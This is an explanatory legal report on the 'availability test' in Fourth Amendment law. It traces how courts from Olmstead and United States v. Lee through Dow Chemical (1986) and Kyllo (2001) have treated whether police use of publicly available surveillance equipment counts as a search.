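# Does Public Availability of a Surveillance Technology Decide Whether Its Use Is a Fourth Amendment Search?

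## When does government observation count as a search?

The Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution limits searches and seizures by government officials. An officer who conducts a search normally needs a warrant, which is a judge's written permission, and good grounds for expecting to find evidence. An officer whose conduct is not a search needs neither. Much of the law on police technology therefore depends on what counts as a search, and since the 1920s American courts have had to decide whether the use of wiretaps, searchlights, binoculars, aerial cameras, thermal imagers and phone records qualifies.

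One way to decide whether government observation is a search is to ask whether the public has access to the technology used. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court let a federal agency photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant, partly because the camera was an ordinary commercial one. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court made availability a condition, referring to devices "in general public use". The resulting idea, which this report calls the availability test, is that police do not conduct a search when they use a tool the public commonly has, but may be conducting one when they use a tool the public lacks. The test grew out of older law about what a search is.

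### The text and its two questions

The Amendment secures people "in their persons, houses, papers, and effects" against "unreasonable searches and seizures". It allows a judge to issue a warrant only on "probable cause", backed by a sworn statement, and requires the warrant to describe the place officers will search and what they will seize.

Courts ask two separate questions under the Fourth Amendment: whether officials conducted a search, and whether the search was reasonable. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the newest ruling on the subject, the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained a man's phone-location records from Google, but it left a lower court to decide whether their warrant made the search reasonable.

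In criminal investigations, reasonableness has a fairly settled meaning. Police must usually persuade a neutral magistrate that there is a "fair probability" of finding evidence in a particular place, and the warrant must confine them to that place and that evidence. There are exceptions, most prominently for emergencies. Officers cannot replace the magistrate's approval with their own restraint. In the Supreme Court's *Katz v. United States* (1967), the gambling case that produced the modern test for a search, FBI agents had strong grounds for suspicion, listened only while the suspect was on the telephone and took great care to overhear nobody else. The Court thought a magistrate could have approved exactly that surveillance, but it reversed the conviction because the agents had not sought a magistrate's approval.

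If an observation is not a search, the Constitution does not require a warrant, suspicion, or limits on whom officers watch and for how long. The dissenters in *Chatrie* stressed that the warrant had confined police to a small area around a robbed bank. The Supreme Court majority answered that if obtaining such location records were not a search, there would be no warrant to impose that limit. Legislators may still forbid a practice that the Constitution permits.

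Courts classify police conduct by what it is at the start, not by what it turns up, because an officer cannot know in advance what a device will reveal. The Fourth Amendment also binds only the government, so a neighbour who spies through a telescope cannot violate it. The neighbour may still break state law, to which *Katz* largely left the right to be let alone by other people. The availability test is therefore slightly odd, because it makes what the state may do depend on what private people own and use.

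### From trespass to privacy

In its early cases on electronic surveillance, the Supreme Court looked for a physical intrusion. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), federal officers spent months listening to the telephones of people who ran a liquor business in Seattle during Prohibition. The officers attached their wires in the basement of an office building and in the streets near the suspects' houses, without trespassing on the suspects' property. Chief Justice Taft concluded that "There was no searching" and no seizure, because the officers had used only their hearing and had entered no house or office. He read the Amendment as covering material things, and considered telephone lines outside a home no more part of it than the highways beside them. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. He thought the Amendment reached every unjustifiable intrusion on privacy, "whatever the means employed",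 a phrase the Court quoted with approval in *Chatrie*.

Under the trespass rule, whether eavesdropping was a search could depend on whether a device touched a wall or entered it. In *Goldman v. United States* (1942), agents held a listening device against the wall of an adjoining room, and the Court found no search. In *Silverman v. United States* (1961), the device went into the wall, and the Court found a search. The law professor Michael Vitiello calls this a "frail distinction" in *Katz v. United States* (2017), an article on that case's fiftieth anniversary. His description seems right, because the people on the other side of the wall lost the same privacy either way.

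*Katz* ended the requirement of a physical intrusion. Charles Katz used a public telephone booth in Los Angeles to pass betting information to Miami and Boston, and FBI agents recorded his end of the calls with a device fixed to the outside of the booth. The government argued that nothing had penetrated the booth and that Katz was as visible inside it as outside because it was partly glass. Justice Stewart wrote for the Court that Katz had tried to shut out "the uninvited ear", not the eye, and that the Amendment "protects people, not places". He reasoned that a caller who closes the door and pays the toll may assume that the conversation stays private. Justice Black, the only dissenter, objected that eavesdropping was an ancient practice that the framers knew well and would have named if they had meant the Amendment to cover it.

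Later courts took their working test from Justice Harlan's concurring opinion. A person has a reasonable expectation of privacy if they have shown an actual expectation of privacy and that expectation is one that society "is prepared to recognize as 'reasonable'". Government agents conduct a search when they intrude on such an expectation. In Harlan's examples, someone at home who leaves an object in plain view of outsiders fails the first condition, because they have shown no intention of keeping it private. People who talk in the open fail the second, because it is unreasonable to expect privacy there.

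"Reasonable" could describe what people in fact expect, or it could express a judgment about how much privacy a free society needs. Vitiello recalls a thought experiment that the law professor Anthony Amsterdam published in 1974. Suppose the government announced on national television that its agents might now enter any home without a warrant. Nobody could then truthfully claim to expect privacy at home, yet it would be strange if the announcement had repealed the Fourth Amendment. In Vitiello's account, the Court has nevertheless almost always asked what a reasonable person might actually believe, and privacy has shrunk as a result. Justice Gorsuch, writing separately in *Chatrie*, complained that "nobody knows" which of the two questions courts must ask under *Katz*. The difference matters a great deal for the availability test, because every cheap new device on the shelves can lower what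 people in fact expect, but sales figures are much weaker evidence of how much privacy people ought to have.

Even after *Katz*, police can conduct a search in either of two ways: by physically intruding on a person, house, paper or effect to get information, or by invading a reasonable expectation of privacy. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a GPS tracker on a car, five Justices relied on the physical intrusion on the vehicle, and an overlapping group of five relied on the driver's expectation of privacy. A camera or sensor that works from a distance doesn't physically intrude on anything, so disputes about such tools are nearly always about privacy.

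### What the Amendment leaves open to police

Police may look at what people knowingly show to the public. This public exposure principle comes from the majority opinion in *Katz*, which applied it even to things a person exposes inside a home or office. *Environmental Protection Agency Overflights and Fourth Amendment Searches* (1980), a Department of Justice legal opinion on the agency's routine flights over possible sources of pollution, gives a simple example from 1974. A state health inspector had walked onto the outdoor grounds of an alfalfa plant and studied the smoke from its stacks. The Supreme Court unanimously found no search, because anyone near the plant could have seen the smoke.

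The Fourth Amendment's protection of land depends on how close the land is to a home. Curtilage is the area immediately around the home, such as a small back garden, and courts protect it much as they protect the home itself. Land beyond the curtilage counts as open fields, even if it is wooded or fenced, and the Court recognises no reasonable expectation of privacy there.

In *Oliver v. United States* (1984), the Supreme Court found no search even though police had entered private land to see what was hidden there. Two Kentucky narcotics agents drove past Oliver's farmhouse to a locked gate with a "No Trespassing" sign, walked around the gate on a footpath and found a field of marijuana more than a mile from the house. Woods, fences and embankments hid the field from every point of public access. The Court reasoned that "effects" means movable belongings, not land, and that growing crops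 is not among the intimate activities the Fourth Amendment protects. It added that fences and signs do not generally stop people from viewing rural land, and that even the defendants agreed the public and police could lawfully survey such land from the air. The agents' trespass under ordinary property law made no difference, because an intrusion is a search only if it falls on something the Amendment protects, and the Amendment does not protect open fields.

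A comparable rule, the third-party doctrine, covers information that a person gives to a business. Someone who hands over information voluntarily usually loses Fourth Amendment protection for it, on the theory that the customer accepts the risk of the business passing it on. The Court applied the doctrine to cheques and deposit slips in a bank's files in *United States v. Miller* (1976), and to the numbers a caller dialled, which the telephone company recorded at the request of police, in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). It declined to extend the doctrine to phone-location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and again in *Chatrie*.

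### Suppression and good faith

Most of these disputes reach a judge because a defendant wants to keep evidence out of a criminal trial. Federal courts have recognised this remedy, called suppression, since *Weeks v. United States* (1914). As Taft retold the case in *Olmstead*, police got a key from a neighbour, entered a lottery suspect's room without a warrant and took papers. The Court held that the trial judge should have returned the papers instead of letting prosecutors use them. *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961) extended the rule to state courts. As a result, judges see surveillance tools mostly in cases where the tool found something incriminating, and seldom hear from people whose surveillance turned up nothing.

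Even if a defendant shows that the government conducted an unlawful search, the court may still admit the evidence. Under the good-faith exception, which the Court established in *United States v. Leon* (1984), a judge may admit evidence from an unlawful search if the officers reasonably relied on a warrant that turned out to be defective. The trial judge in *Chatrie* thought the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the location data under this exception.

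### The searchlight in *United States v. Lee*

The Court first considered a tool that helps officers see in *United States v. Lee* (1927), a year before *Olmstead*. In February 1925, a Coast Guard boatswain followed a motor boat out of Gloucester harbour in Massachusetts. He lost it after sundown, apparently in fog, and found it again 24 miles from land, beside a schooner in an area known as Rum Row. He shone a searchlight on the boat, which was carrying Lee, two companions and 71 cases of grain alcohol. An appeals court set aside Lee's conviction because it held that the Coast Guard had no authority to search an American vessel that far from land.

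The Supreme Court reinstated the case against Lee in a short opinion by Brandeis. Most of it concerns the Coast Guard's powers at sea, and Brandeis held that any search of the boat was lawful because it accompanied a lawful arrest. He added that the evidence showed no search at sea. The boatswain had used a searchlight, but nobody had shown "any exploration below decks or under hatches", and the liquor may have been on deck, as far as the record showed. He wrote that using the light was "comparable to the use of a marine glass or a field glass" and that the Constitution did not prohibit it.

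The remark is weak authority because it takes up only a few lines beside another sufficient ground, and no lawyer appeared for Lee to argue against it. It has still been influential because the comparison is persuasive on its facts. The searchlight and the field glass both help an officer see what a person has left in the open, and neither reveals what is below deck. *Katz* cites *Lee* for the principle of public exposure. Taft also cited it in his *Olmstead* opinion, which held that wiretapping was not a search. Brandeis, who had written *Lee*, dissented in *Olmstead* and evidently saw no such connection between the cases.

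Lower courts later treated binoculars much as Brandeis had treated the searchlight. The Department of Justice collected examples in its 1980 opinion, including a 1979 California decision that allowed police to use binoculars and a telephoto lens from an aircraft at 1,500 to 2,000 feet because they could have seen the marijuana patch with the naked eye, though in less detail. A federal court in Hawaii had reached the opposite result in 1976, when agents used a telescope to look into an apartment. The Supreme Court of Hawaii allowed binoculars from a helicopter in 1977 but warned that "highly sophisticated viewing devices" might be treated differently.

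In *Lee*, Brandeis did not mention how many people owned a searchlight or a field glass, and his reasoning would apply equally to a rare instrument, as long as the cargo was on deck. By 1980, public availability had also become a consideration. The Environmental Protection Agency argued in a draft memorandum that its flights over factories were not searches if, among other conditions, its equipment was no more sophisticated than what anyone could buy. The Department of Justice judged the memorandum "substantially correct".

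## What did Dow Chemical decide about the camera?

The dispute in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986) began in 1977, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was checking whether two coal-burning power houses at a Dow plant met federal air-quality standards. The plant covered 2,000 acres in Midland, Michigan, and much of its equipment stood in the open between buildings. Dow left the equipment uncovered mainly for safety, because a closed building would trap toxic or explosive fumes after an accident. Roofing just one unit would have cost about $15 million. On the ground, Dow protected the site with an 8-foot fence, guards, closed-circuit television, motion detectors and a ban on unauthorised cameras, and spent at least $3.25 million a year on security.

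EPA inspectors visited the power houses with Dow's consent in September 1977 (the Supreme Court's opinion puts the visit in early 1978). In December the agency asked to return and take photographs, and Dow refused. The agency told Dow it might seek a warrant, but on 6 February 1978 it instead hired Abrams Aerial Survey Corporation, a private firm in Lansing. The next afternoon an Abrams aircraft made at least six passes over the plant, at 12,000, 3,000 and 1,200 feet, and its crew took about 75 colour photographs.

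The crew used a mapping camera that was mounted on the aircraft's floor and had cost more than $22,000. Abrams described it as the "finest precision aerial camera available". Some of the photographs taken from 1,200 feet could be enlarged to a scale of one inch to 20 feet without much loss of detail, and under magnification a viewer could make out pipes and power lines half an inch thick. Dow learned of the flight a few weeks later from someone outside the EPA, and sued. The photographs seem to have been of little use to the EPA. Dow's lawyer, Jane Gootee, told the Justices that they showed no smoke from the power houses and were worthless in the enforcement case, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument.

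### The lower courts

Dow won in the trial court. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. US, by and Through Gorsuch*, Judge James Harvey (1982) permanently barred the EPA from photographing the plant from the air. The EPA had admitted that the flight was a "search", so Harvey focused on whether it was reasonable. He relied mainly on the law of business inspections, under which an agency generally needs a warrant unless it regulates an industry, such as firearms or mining, so closely that owners expect regular visits. He also applied the *Katz* test as an alternative ground. He concluded from Dow's security that it wanted privacy in the inner parts of the plant, and from trade-secret laws that society accepted that wish as reasonable.

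The EPA argued that its camera could record only what the eye could see. Harvey examined the photographs and disagreed, finding that the camera "saw a great deal more than the human eye could ever see". He acknowledged that the agency had "only used equipment which was commercially available", but still asked where courts would draw the line if he allowed the method here. He thought Fourth Amendment protection should broaden as the government's equipment improved.

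The federal appeals court reversed. Judge Merritt (1984), in *Dow Chemical Company, Plaintiff-appellee, v. United States of America*, reasoned that people expect privacy from particular kinds of observers. The New York Stock Exchange, for example, keeps the public off its trading floor but lets visitors watch from above. Dow had guarded against people at the fence but, in Merritt's view, not against aircraft, even though the plant lay under the path of planes taking off and landing at a nearby airport. He also declined to treat the spaces between factory buildings as curtilage, because the law protects curtilage for the sake of the intimate home life that extends outside the house.

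Merritt thought the camera's power could matter in another setting, and that the EPA would have conducted a search if the photographs had shown the inside of Dow's offices, file rooms or eating areas. Dow had not explained what private interest in the outdoor spaces made a magnified view of them objectionable. Merritt did not consider whether members of the public could buy such a camera.

### Four reasons and a narrow holding

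The Supreme Court upheld Merritt's decision on 19 May 1986, by five votes to four on the Fourth Amendment question. Chief Justice Burger, writing for the majority, gave several reasons without saying how much weight each carried.

Burger wrote most about the kind of place the EPA had photographed. He accepted that Dow had a reasonable expectation of privacy inside its buildings, and that officials who physically entered an enclosed area would raise "significantly different questions". He placed the outdoor areas somewhere between open fields and curtilage, but thought them closer to open fields for aerial surveillance, because family life does not take place there and because Dow was claiming protection for land equal to "a half dozen family farms". He added that business owners have a weaker claim to privacy than householders.

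The aircraft had also stayed in public airspace. Dow conceded that EPA staff could have flown over and looked at the plant with the naked eye, or photographed it from a nearby hillside. In *California v. Ciraolo*, decided the same day, the Court allowed police to look into a fenced back garden from 1,000 feet without a warrant. The main remaining dispute was therefore what the camera added to the view.

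Burger contrasted a "unique sensory device" that could penetrate walls and record conversations with the EPA's "conventional, albeit precise, commercial camera commonly used in mapmaking". Earlier in the opinion, he wrote that anyone with an airplane and an aerial camera could easily have taken the same pictures. This is true but proves little, since anyone with the right equipment can duplicate almost any kind of surveillance.

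Burger's remaining reason was that the photographs revealed nothing intimate. They showed more than a person could see unaided, but he described them as an outline of buildings and equipment. The half-inch power lines were visible only because they stood out against snow, and nobody could recognise a face, a document or an object as small as a class ring. Dow had shown what further enlargement might reveal, but Burger cited an earlier ruling that a potential invasion of privacy is not a search until it happens. He concluded that enhancing human vision "somewhat, at least to the degree here" raised no constitutional problem.

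The stated holding is much narrower than this discussion. Burger held that "the taking of aerial photographs of an industrial plant complex from navigable airspace" was not a search that the Fourth Amendment prohibits. That sentence specifies the activity, the place and the vantage point, but does not mention whether the camera was commercial, common or cheap. Burger did rely on the camera being ordinary as one reason for the result, so later courts could fairly give that some weight. But nothing in the opinion shows that Dow would have won if Abrams had built the same camera itself.

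Summaries of the case soon made availability look more central than it does in the opinion. The official syllabus, a summary by court staff that is not part of the opinion, contrasts the camera with a "unique sensory device not available to the public". In the opinion, the unique device is one that penetrates walls, and availability comes up only in the next paragraph. The Environmental Law Reporter (1986) likewise included the commercial mapping camera in its account of what the Court "held". But Modak-Truran (1986), in *Warrantless Aerial Surveillance After Ciraolo and Dow Chemical*, thought that Ciraolo and Dow Chemical, decided the same day, both depended on how intrusive the technique was.

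### "As the Government concedes"

The availability test grew out of a sentence that follows the description of the camera. "It may well be, as the Government concedes," Burger wrote, that the Constitution "might" forbid warrantless surveillance with highly sophisticated equipment "not generally available to the public, such as satellite technology".

The sentence is dictum, a remark the Court did not need in order to rule against Dow, because the EPA had not used a satellite or anything like one. The government had already conceded the point, so no one argued the other side. Justice Powell was unsure of the sentence's status, writing in dissent that the Court "suggests, if not holds" that satellite photography would have led to a different result.

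Even if the sentence were a binding rule, it would answer only half of the question. It suggests that using equipment the public lacks might be a search, but this does not mean that using publicly available equipment never is. Similarly, a rule that unlicensed drivers may be fined would not mean that licensed drivers can never be fined.

Burger's wording was also broader than the concession made at oral argument. Alan Horowitz, the government's lawyer, had spoken of "space age technology" that was "only available to the Pentagon or the military". Much equipment is neither exclusive to the military nor "generally available to the public". The mapping camera was an example, since private firms used it but ordinary people did not own one. A Justice raised this with Horowitz, observing that a $20,000 camera was "rather special". Horowitz replied that it was not special for aerial photographers,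 and cited a sworn statement that an ordinary 35-millimetre camera could have captured the same detail. The Justice, who owned a 35-millimetre camera, asked whether it could pick out a half-inch pipe.

Horowitz also addressed whether the constitutional rule would change as people grew used to more sophisticated technology. He thought some change was inevitable under a test based on expectations. In 1900, he said, Dow could have expected that nobody would take such pictures, because nobody could. A Justice suggested that the government might then simply educate everyone about its investigative powers. Horowitz replied, with an example much like Amsterdam's, that government cameras in every house, as in Orwell's *1984*, would violate the Fourth Amendment even if officials announced them in advance. His answer limits the government's own argument, because if familiarity with a technology cannot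 by itself remove constitutional protection, a court must consider more than whether the public has the technology.

### The agency's statutory powers

Burger used a similar phrase outside the Fourth Amendment part of the opinion, where he addressed Dow's argument that Congress had not authorized the EPA to make the flights. The Clean Air Act gives inspectors a right to enter premises once they present their credentials, and Harvey had concluded that Congress meant them to inspect from the ground. He thought it would be odd for an official to show credentials at the gate and then point to an aircraft overhead.

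Burger replied that the Act added to the agency's general powers of investigation. Congress did not have to list every technique, and the EPA needed no express permission to use "methods of observation commonly available to the public at large". All nine Justices agreed with this part of the opinion.

The phrase concerns what Congress has authorised an agency to do. An agency may have authority to use a method and still need a warrant before using it, as often happens with physical inspections of businesses. Because these questions are separate, Powell was consistent when he joined the statutory part of the opinion and dissented on the Fourth Amendment. A lawyer who cites the statutory passage as a rule about searches is therefore relying on a unanimous holding for a constitutional point that it did not address.

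### Powell's dissent

Powell, writing for himself and Justices Brennan, Marshall and Blackmun, thought the majority had ignored the central question under *Katz*, whether Dow had a reasonable expectation of privacy. He wrote that the majority's observations about the type of camera "shed no light" on that question. In his view, public air travel over Midland did not help the government either, because an airline passenger who glanced down could not have seen what the photographs showed.

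Powell argued that the laws protecting trade secrets show that society takes commercial privacy seriously. Burger answered that these laws stop competitors from exploiting secrets, and that the EPA wanted to regulate Dow, not compete with it. He added that they would not stop a mapmaker or a casual passenger from taking pictures. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks trade-secret law marks the boundary of the Fourth Amendment, but it does less to weaken Powell's more modest claim.

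The two sides also disagreed about whether Dow had tried to prevent aerial photography. Powell pointed out that Dow's employees noted the identification numbers of suspicious aircraft, traced the pilots and asked for any film. If a photographer refused, Dow sued. Burger thought that following up after a flight did not count as protecting the plant from cameras. Horowitz had gone further and treated the monitoring as evidence that Dow knew people might photograph the plant. On his argument, an owner who watches more carefully for intruders has a weaker claim to privacy, which seems perverse.

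Powell criticized the majority's reasoning about the camera most sharply in two footnotes. In note 12 he observed that, under this reasoning, Dow had no reasonable expectation of privacy from a $22,000 mapping camera but did have one from a satellite. He called this kind of distinction "wholly unknown" in Fourth Amendment law. In note 13 he argued that the distinction also made no sense on the facts, because the EPA could hardly have learned more about Dow's technology from satellite photographs. He added that members of the public were unlikely to buy $22,000 cameras.

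Powell was thus arguing both that the camera would fail an availability test and that courts should not use such a test. Whether the camera would fail depends on what "available" means. Powell was surely right that few people would buy one, but the EPA had instead hired a local firm, as anyone with enough money could have done, a point Horowitz stressed at the argument. Burger did not say whether a technology is available when people commonly own it, when they can buy it or when they can pay someone else to use it.

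Powell objected more broadly that if availability became the standard, privacy rights would be "seriously at risk" as new technology spread. He would have required the EPA to get an administrative warrant, which an agency can justify with reasonable inspection standards instead of probable cause in the criminal sense. That would not have been a great burden here, since Horowitz told the Justices that the agency probably could have obtained one.

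### Changing one fact at a time

To judge how much availability mattered, suppose that Abrams had flown the same camera at the same height over a family's back garden. The camera would be just as available, but the government's position would be weaker. Burger called it "important" that the plant was not immediately beside a private home, and *Ciraolo* had approved only what officers saw with the naked eye. If the camera had captured the inside of the house, the government would probably have lost. Merritt accepted that enhanced viewing of a home's interior is a search, and he relied on an earlier telescope case that did not depend on the telescope being rare.

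Suppose a satellite had taken the same photographs of the plant. Dow would have lost just as much privacy, yet Burger's dictum suggests that the EPA might have needed a warrant. This is the one variation in which availability could decide the outcome, and it is where Powell's criticism is strongest. Even then, satellites were a doubtful example of technology closed to the public, because Congress had passed a law to commercialise land remote sensing in July 1984. The CIA's *Civil Satellite Remote-Sensing Programs* contains the text of that law.

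If the EPA had instead recorded conversations inside Dow's offices, using an ordinary device would not have been a defense. Burger wrote that an electronic device that penetrated walls or windows to record confidential discussions would raise "very different and far more serious questions". He did not make this depend on whether the public could buy the device. In *Katz*, too, the Court had found a search without asking whether the public could buy the FBI's recording equipment.

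A smaller change would be to keep the plant and the camera but enlarge the photographs until someone could read a document. Burger's footnote implies that this could have been a different case, because he relied on the photographs showing no recognisable faces or secret papers. At the argument, a Justice asked about photographing papers on a desk through the glass walls of an office building, and Horowitz admitted that this would be a harder case than Dow's.

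In most of these variations, the answer changes because of the place or the information, even though the equipment is just as available. The opinion therefore gives little support to the idea that officers may always use common equipment. At most, it supports a presumption that they may use it when they look at exposed, non-residential places and learn nothing intimate.

### From legal advice to instructions for officers

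Government lawyers were already using commercial availability as a guide in the Department of Justice's 1980 opinion on EPA overflights. The agency's equipment then included infrared cameras and the "Enviro-Pod", which was roughly equivalent to a good 35-millimetre camera. The lawyers noted that such cameras and infrared scanners were on the market.

The Department's lawyers did not treat that as enough. They listed six considerations, none of them conclusive: the observer's altitude, the type of location, the nature of what the observer saw, any efforts at concealment, the equipment, and how often aircraft flew over. On equipment, they approved "commercially available visual aids" that only gave a more detailed view of things a person had not concealed. They were more doubtful about using infrared equipment to find underground discharges, because courts had treated the use of X-rays and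 metal detectors to reveal hidden objects as a search. The infrared scanner was also commercially available, so their doubt came from what it might reveal.

The EPA took this approach in its case against Dow, proposing six factors that match the Department's almost exactly. Harvey listed them in a footnote. Burger did not cite the 1980 opinion, but he discussed many of the same factors, including the place, the airspace, the equipment and the lack of concealment.

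After the Supreme Court's decision, availability became part of the advice to police. In a December article on aerial surveillance in the *Law Enforcement Bulletin* (FBI, 1989), Special Agent A. Louis DiPietro of the FBI Academy attributed the result in *Dow Chemical* partly to the fact that the camera "was available to the public", and described the Court's remark about more sophisticated equipment as a suggestion. He advised officers choosing a device to consider its "general availability" on the open market, how fully they would use its capabilities, and where the aircraft would be.

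DiPietro treated availability as only a partial defence. In his view, police could use the mapping camera to photograph marijuana in an open field and enlarge the picture until the shape of each leaf was visible. But using the same camera from a hovering helicopter to read someone's mail or observe intimate details inside a home would clearly affect interests the Fourth Amendment protects. He gave officers no price, sales figure or other measure for deciding when a device was generally available.

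## What did Kyllo mean by a device in general public use?

*Dow Chemical* concerned a factory, and the U.S. Supreme Court did not take up the harder case of a home until *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), fifteen years later. Federal agents had pointed a thermal imager at a house from the street. A thermal imager works much like a video camera, but it detects infrared radiation, which almost everything emits and the eye cannot see. On its screen, warm surfaces look white, cool ones black, and the rest shades of grey.

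William Elliott, an agent of the Department of the Interior, suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana in his home, one unit of a triplex in Florence, Oregon. Indoor growers typically need high-intensity lamps, which give off heat. At 3:20 a.m. on 16 January 1992, Elliott and a colleague scanned the building for a few minutes from the streets in front and behind. The roof over Kyllo's garage and one side wall were hotter than the rest of his home, and much warmer than the neighbouring units. Elliott correctly inferred that Kyllo was using halide lamps to grow marijuana. A magistrate issued a warrant based on the scan, Kyllo's utility bills and tips from informants, and agents found more than 100 plants.

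The agents could not see much in the images. The trial court found that the device could not penetrate walls or windows and produced only a "crude visual image" of heat leaving the outside of the house. According to an expert report that Kyllo put in evidence, the default setting showed little more than the building's outline. The walls and roof stood out only after someone turned up the gain and contrast, which made them look hotter than they were.

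Kyllo lost in the federal appeals court, as defendants had in most other appeals courts that had considered thermal imaging. On 11 June 2001 the Supreme Court reversed, five to four, and held that the scan was a search. Justice Scalia wrote the majority opinion, joined by Justices Souter, Thomas, Ginsburg and Breyer. Justice Stevens dissented, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justices O'Connor and Kennedy. Stevens, Rehnquist and O'Connor had been in the majority in *Dow Chemical*. The Court left the trial judge to decide whether the warrant could stand without the thermal evidence.

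### Heat that has left the house

Stevens thought the principle of public exposure settled the case. He compared heat that has escaped from a building to the smell from a kitchen or an opium den, which nobody can reasonably expect to stay private. A passer-by might notice snow melting faster on one part of a roof, and a neighbour might let an officer onto her land to check with a thermometer. Stevens saw no constitutional difference if the officer took a similar reading from across the street. He called this "off-the-wall" observation and contrasted it with "through-the-wall" surveillance, which gives direct access to what is inside. The agents had measured the outside of the house, and he did not think that drawing a conclusion from those measurements was a search. He considered Kyllo's privacy interest "at best trivial", because people insulate their homes to keep the heat in, not to stop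 others from detecting it.

Scalia replied that a powerful directional microphone also picks up only sound that has left a house, and that the FBI's device in *Katz* had recorded only sound that reached the outside of the telephone booth. If information became public as soon as it crossed a wall, the government would have won *Katz*. He thought the melting snow was irrelevant. Police might learn how many people live in a house by watching it for a year, but they still may not break in to count them. On the night of the scan, no outside observer could have detected the relative heat of Kyllo's home without an imager.

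Stevens tried to distinguish *Katz* by pointing out that the FBI had heard the words of a conversation, whereas the imager was more like a device that measures only how loudly someone is speaking. This is a fair point about how much the agents learned, but a less convincing reason to treat the heat as public, because the agents cared about the temperature of the garage roof only for what it suggested about the rooms below.

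### The parts of the rule

Scalia stated his rule twice, in slightly different words. Taken together, the two versions apply when police use a sense-enhancing device that is "not in general public use" to learn something about the inside of a home that they could not otherwise have learned without a physical intrusion.

The reference to sense-enhancing technology distinguishes Kyllo's case from ordinary looking. Scalia accepted that police may look at a home from a public street with the naked eye, and he said the Court had not yet decided how much technological help was too much. Stevens objected that the rule would also cover a machine that detects drugs as a trained dog does, even though the Court had held in 1983 that a dog's sniff is not a search when it reveals only whether narcotics are present.

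The information must concern the interior of a home, but it need not be sensitive. The government pointed out that the scan had revealed no "intimate details", which had been one of Burger's reasons for ruling against Dow. Scalia answered that a factory does not share the home's protection, and that inside a home "all details are intimate details". An officer who opens the front door a crack and sees only the rug has still conducted a search. Scalia also refused to rank details because no officer could know beforehand whether a scan would reveal an intimate one. A crude imager might reveal when "the lady of the house" takes her nightly bath, and a sophisticated one might show only that someone had left a closet light on. Stevens replied that a rule against intrusive devices should protect offices and telephone booths as well. Scalia's rule does not cover them, so they remain subject to the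 general *Katz* test.

The agents must also have learned something that "would previously have been unknowable without physical intrusion". The word "previously" refers to a time before police had the device. When shops begin to sell thermal imagers, that does not change what an officer could have learned from the pavement at that time.

Slobogin (2002), in *Peeping Techno-Toms and the Fourth Amendment*, points out that this condition creates its own exception. On his reading of *Kyllo*, police may use any device, common or rare, to see what they could have seen with the naked eye from a lawful position. He thinks courts will struggle to apply this exception, because police usually turn to equipment when they fear that the target would notice them watching. If they could not have watched unnoticed, it is hard to say that the details were visible without the device.

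Scalia did not give a number of owners, a price or a test for deciding when a device is in general public use. His wording also differs from Burger's remark about satellites in *Dow Chemical*, which referred to equipment "not generally available to the public". A device can be available to the public without being in general use, as is true of many things that anyone can rent but very few people use.

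### Thousands of imagers for rent

Stevens doubted that the imager would fail such a test. In a footnote he collected figures from the trial record. The manufacturer had made close to 1,000 units of the model Elliott used and about 4,000 to 5,000 of its predecessor, and a similar competing product numbered 5,000 to 6,000 units. According to the record, the device was "readily available to the public", and anyone could rent one from half a dozen national companies by calling a toll-free number. Stevens suggested, perhaps with some irony, that the Court should order a hearing on whether this amounted to general public use.

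These figures measure availability well but use rather poorly. They add up to at most 12,000 imagers for a population of about 280 million, and they count units manufactured, not households or businesses that owned one. But a federal trial court in Pennsylvania had written in 1992 that thermal imaging was "off the shelf" and had been in general use for fifteen years, and an appeals court quoted the remark in 1995. Slobogin cites it, but also reports that in early 2002 even a cheap imager cost more than $12,000. Burger had treated the mapping camera in *Dow Chemical*, which cost even more, as ordinary commercial equipment. It is hard to see how availability alone could make the use of the imager a search and the use of the camera not one. The difference between a factory yard and a house explains the two results much better.

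Slobogin finds at least three possible meanings of "general public use": that people can readily obtain the device, that they often use it, or that they often use it for the purpose the police had in mind. Almost nothing would qualify under the third meaning, since few people use even binoculars to look into other people's homes. Scalia's only hint is his remark that the Court could "quite confidently say" that thermal imaging is not "routine", which suggests that he was thinking about how often people use a device, not whether they could rent one. He wrote this in the present tense, nine years after the scan, so it is also unclear whether a court should look at the date of the surveillance or the date of its own decision.

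Stevens had a deeper objection, which resembles Powell's in *Dow Chemical*. Under the majority's rule, he wrote, protection apparently "dissipates as soon as" the technology comes into general public use. He called this criterion "somewhat perverse" because the threat to privacy is likely to grow as intrusive equipment becomes easier to get.

Stevens's own standard would have avoided the problem. He would have found a search only when a device gives its user "the functional equivalent of actual presence" in a private area, and he would have left most questions about future technology to legislators. This would not have helped Kyllo, since Stevens thought the imager fell far short of that standard. But the standard would treat a device that shows people moving behind a wall the same way whether only the police have it or every hardware shop sells it. If general public use removes protection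 under the majority's rule, the dissent could protect residents better against a device that is both powerful and common.

### A requirement or only a factor?

Whether general public use of a device removes protection depends on whether Kyllo's condition is a requirement or a factor. If it is a requirement, a resident must show that the device was uncommon, or the police win. If it is a factor, a court may give some weight to how common the device was and still find a search.

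The argument for reading "general public use" as a requirement is that the phrase appears in both statements of the rule, and the second, near the end of the opinion, reads like a formal holding. The Court's staff also used the phrase in the syllabus. *Constitutional Criminal Procedure*, an online casebook, lists "not in use by the general public" as one of four elements of Scalia's test.

Scalia's first statement of the rule is more cautious. He wrote that obtaining such information is a search "at least where (as here)" the technology is not in general public use. By writing "at least", he left open whether it is also a search when the technology is in general public use. The later version begins "Where, as here", and it too describes only what is enough for a search. As with Burger's remark about satellites, the opposite facts don't necessarily produce the opposite result.

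Footnote 6 supports the same conclusion more strongly. In it Scalia answered Stevens's complaint that the majority had introduced uncertainty. He described the majority as noting that general public use "may be a factor", and said that Stevens's quarrel was "not with us but with this Court's precedent". He then quoted *Ciraolo*, where the Court had reasoned that nobody could expect privacy from naked-eye observation at 1,000 feet in an age of routine flight. Since thermal imaging was plainly not routine, he concluded, "we decline in this case to reexamine that factor."

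Scalia called general public use a factor twice in one footnote, though the first time he said only that it "may be" one. He also implied that the Court might reconsider it in a case where it made a difference. It made no difference in Kyllo's case because Scalia considered the imager uncommon, so the Court did not have to decide how to treat a common device, and it did not.

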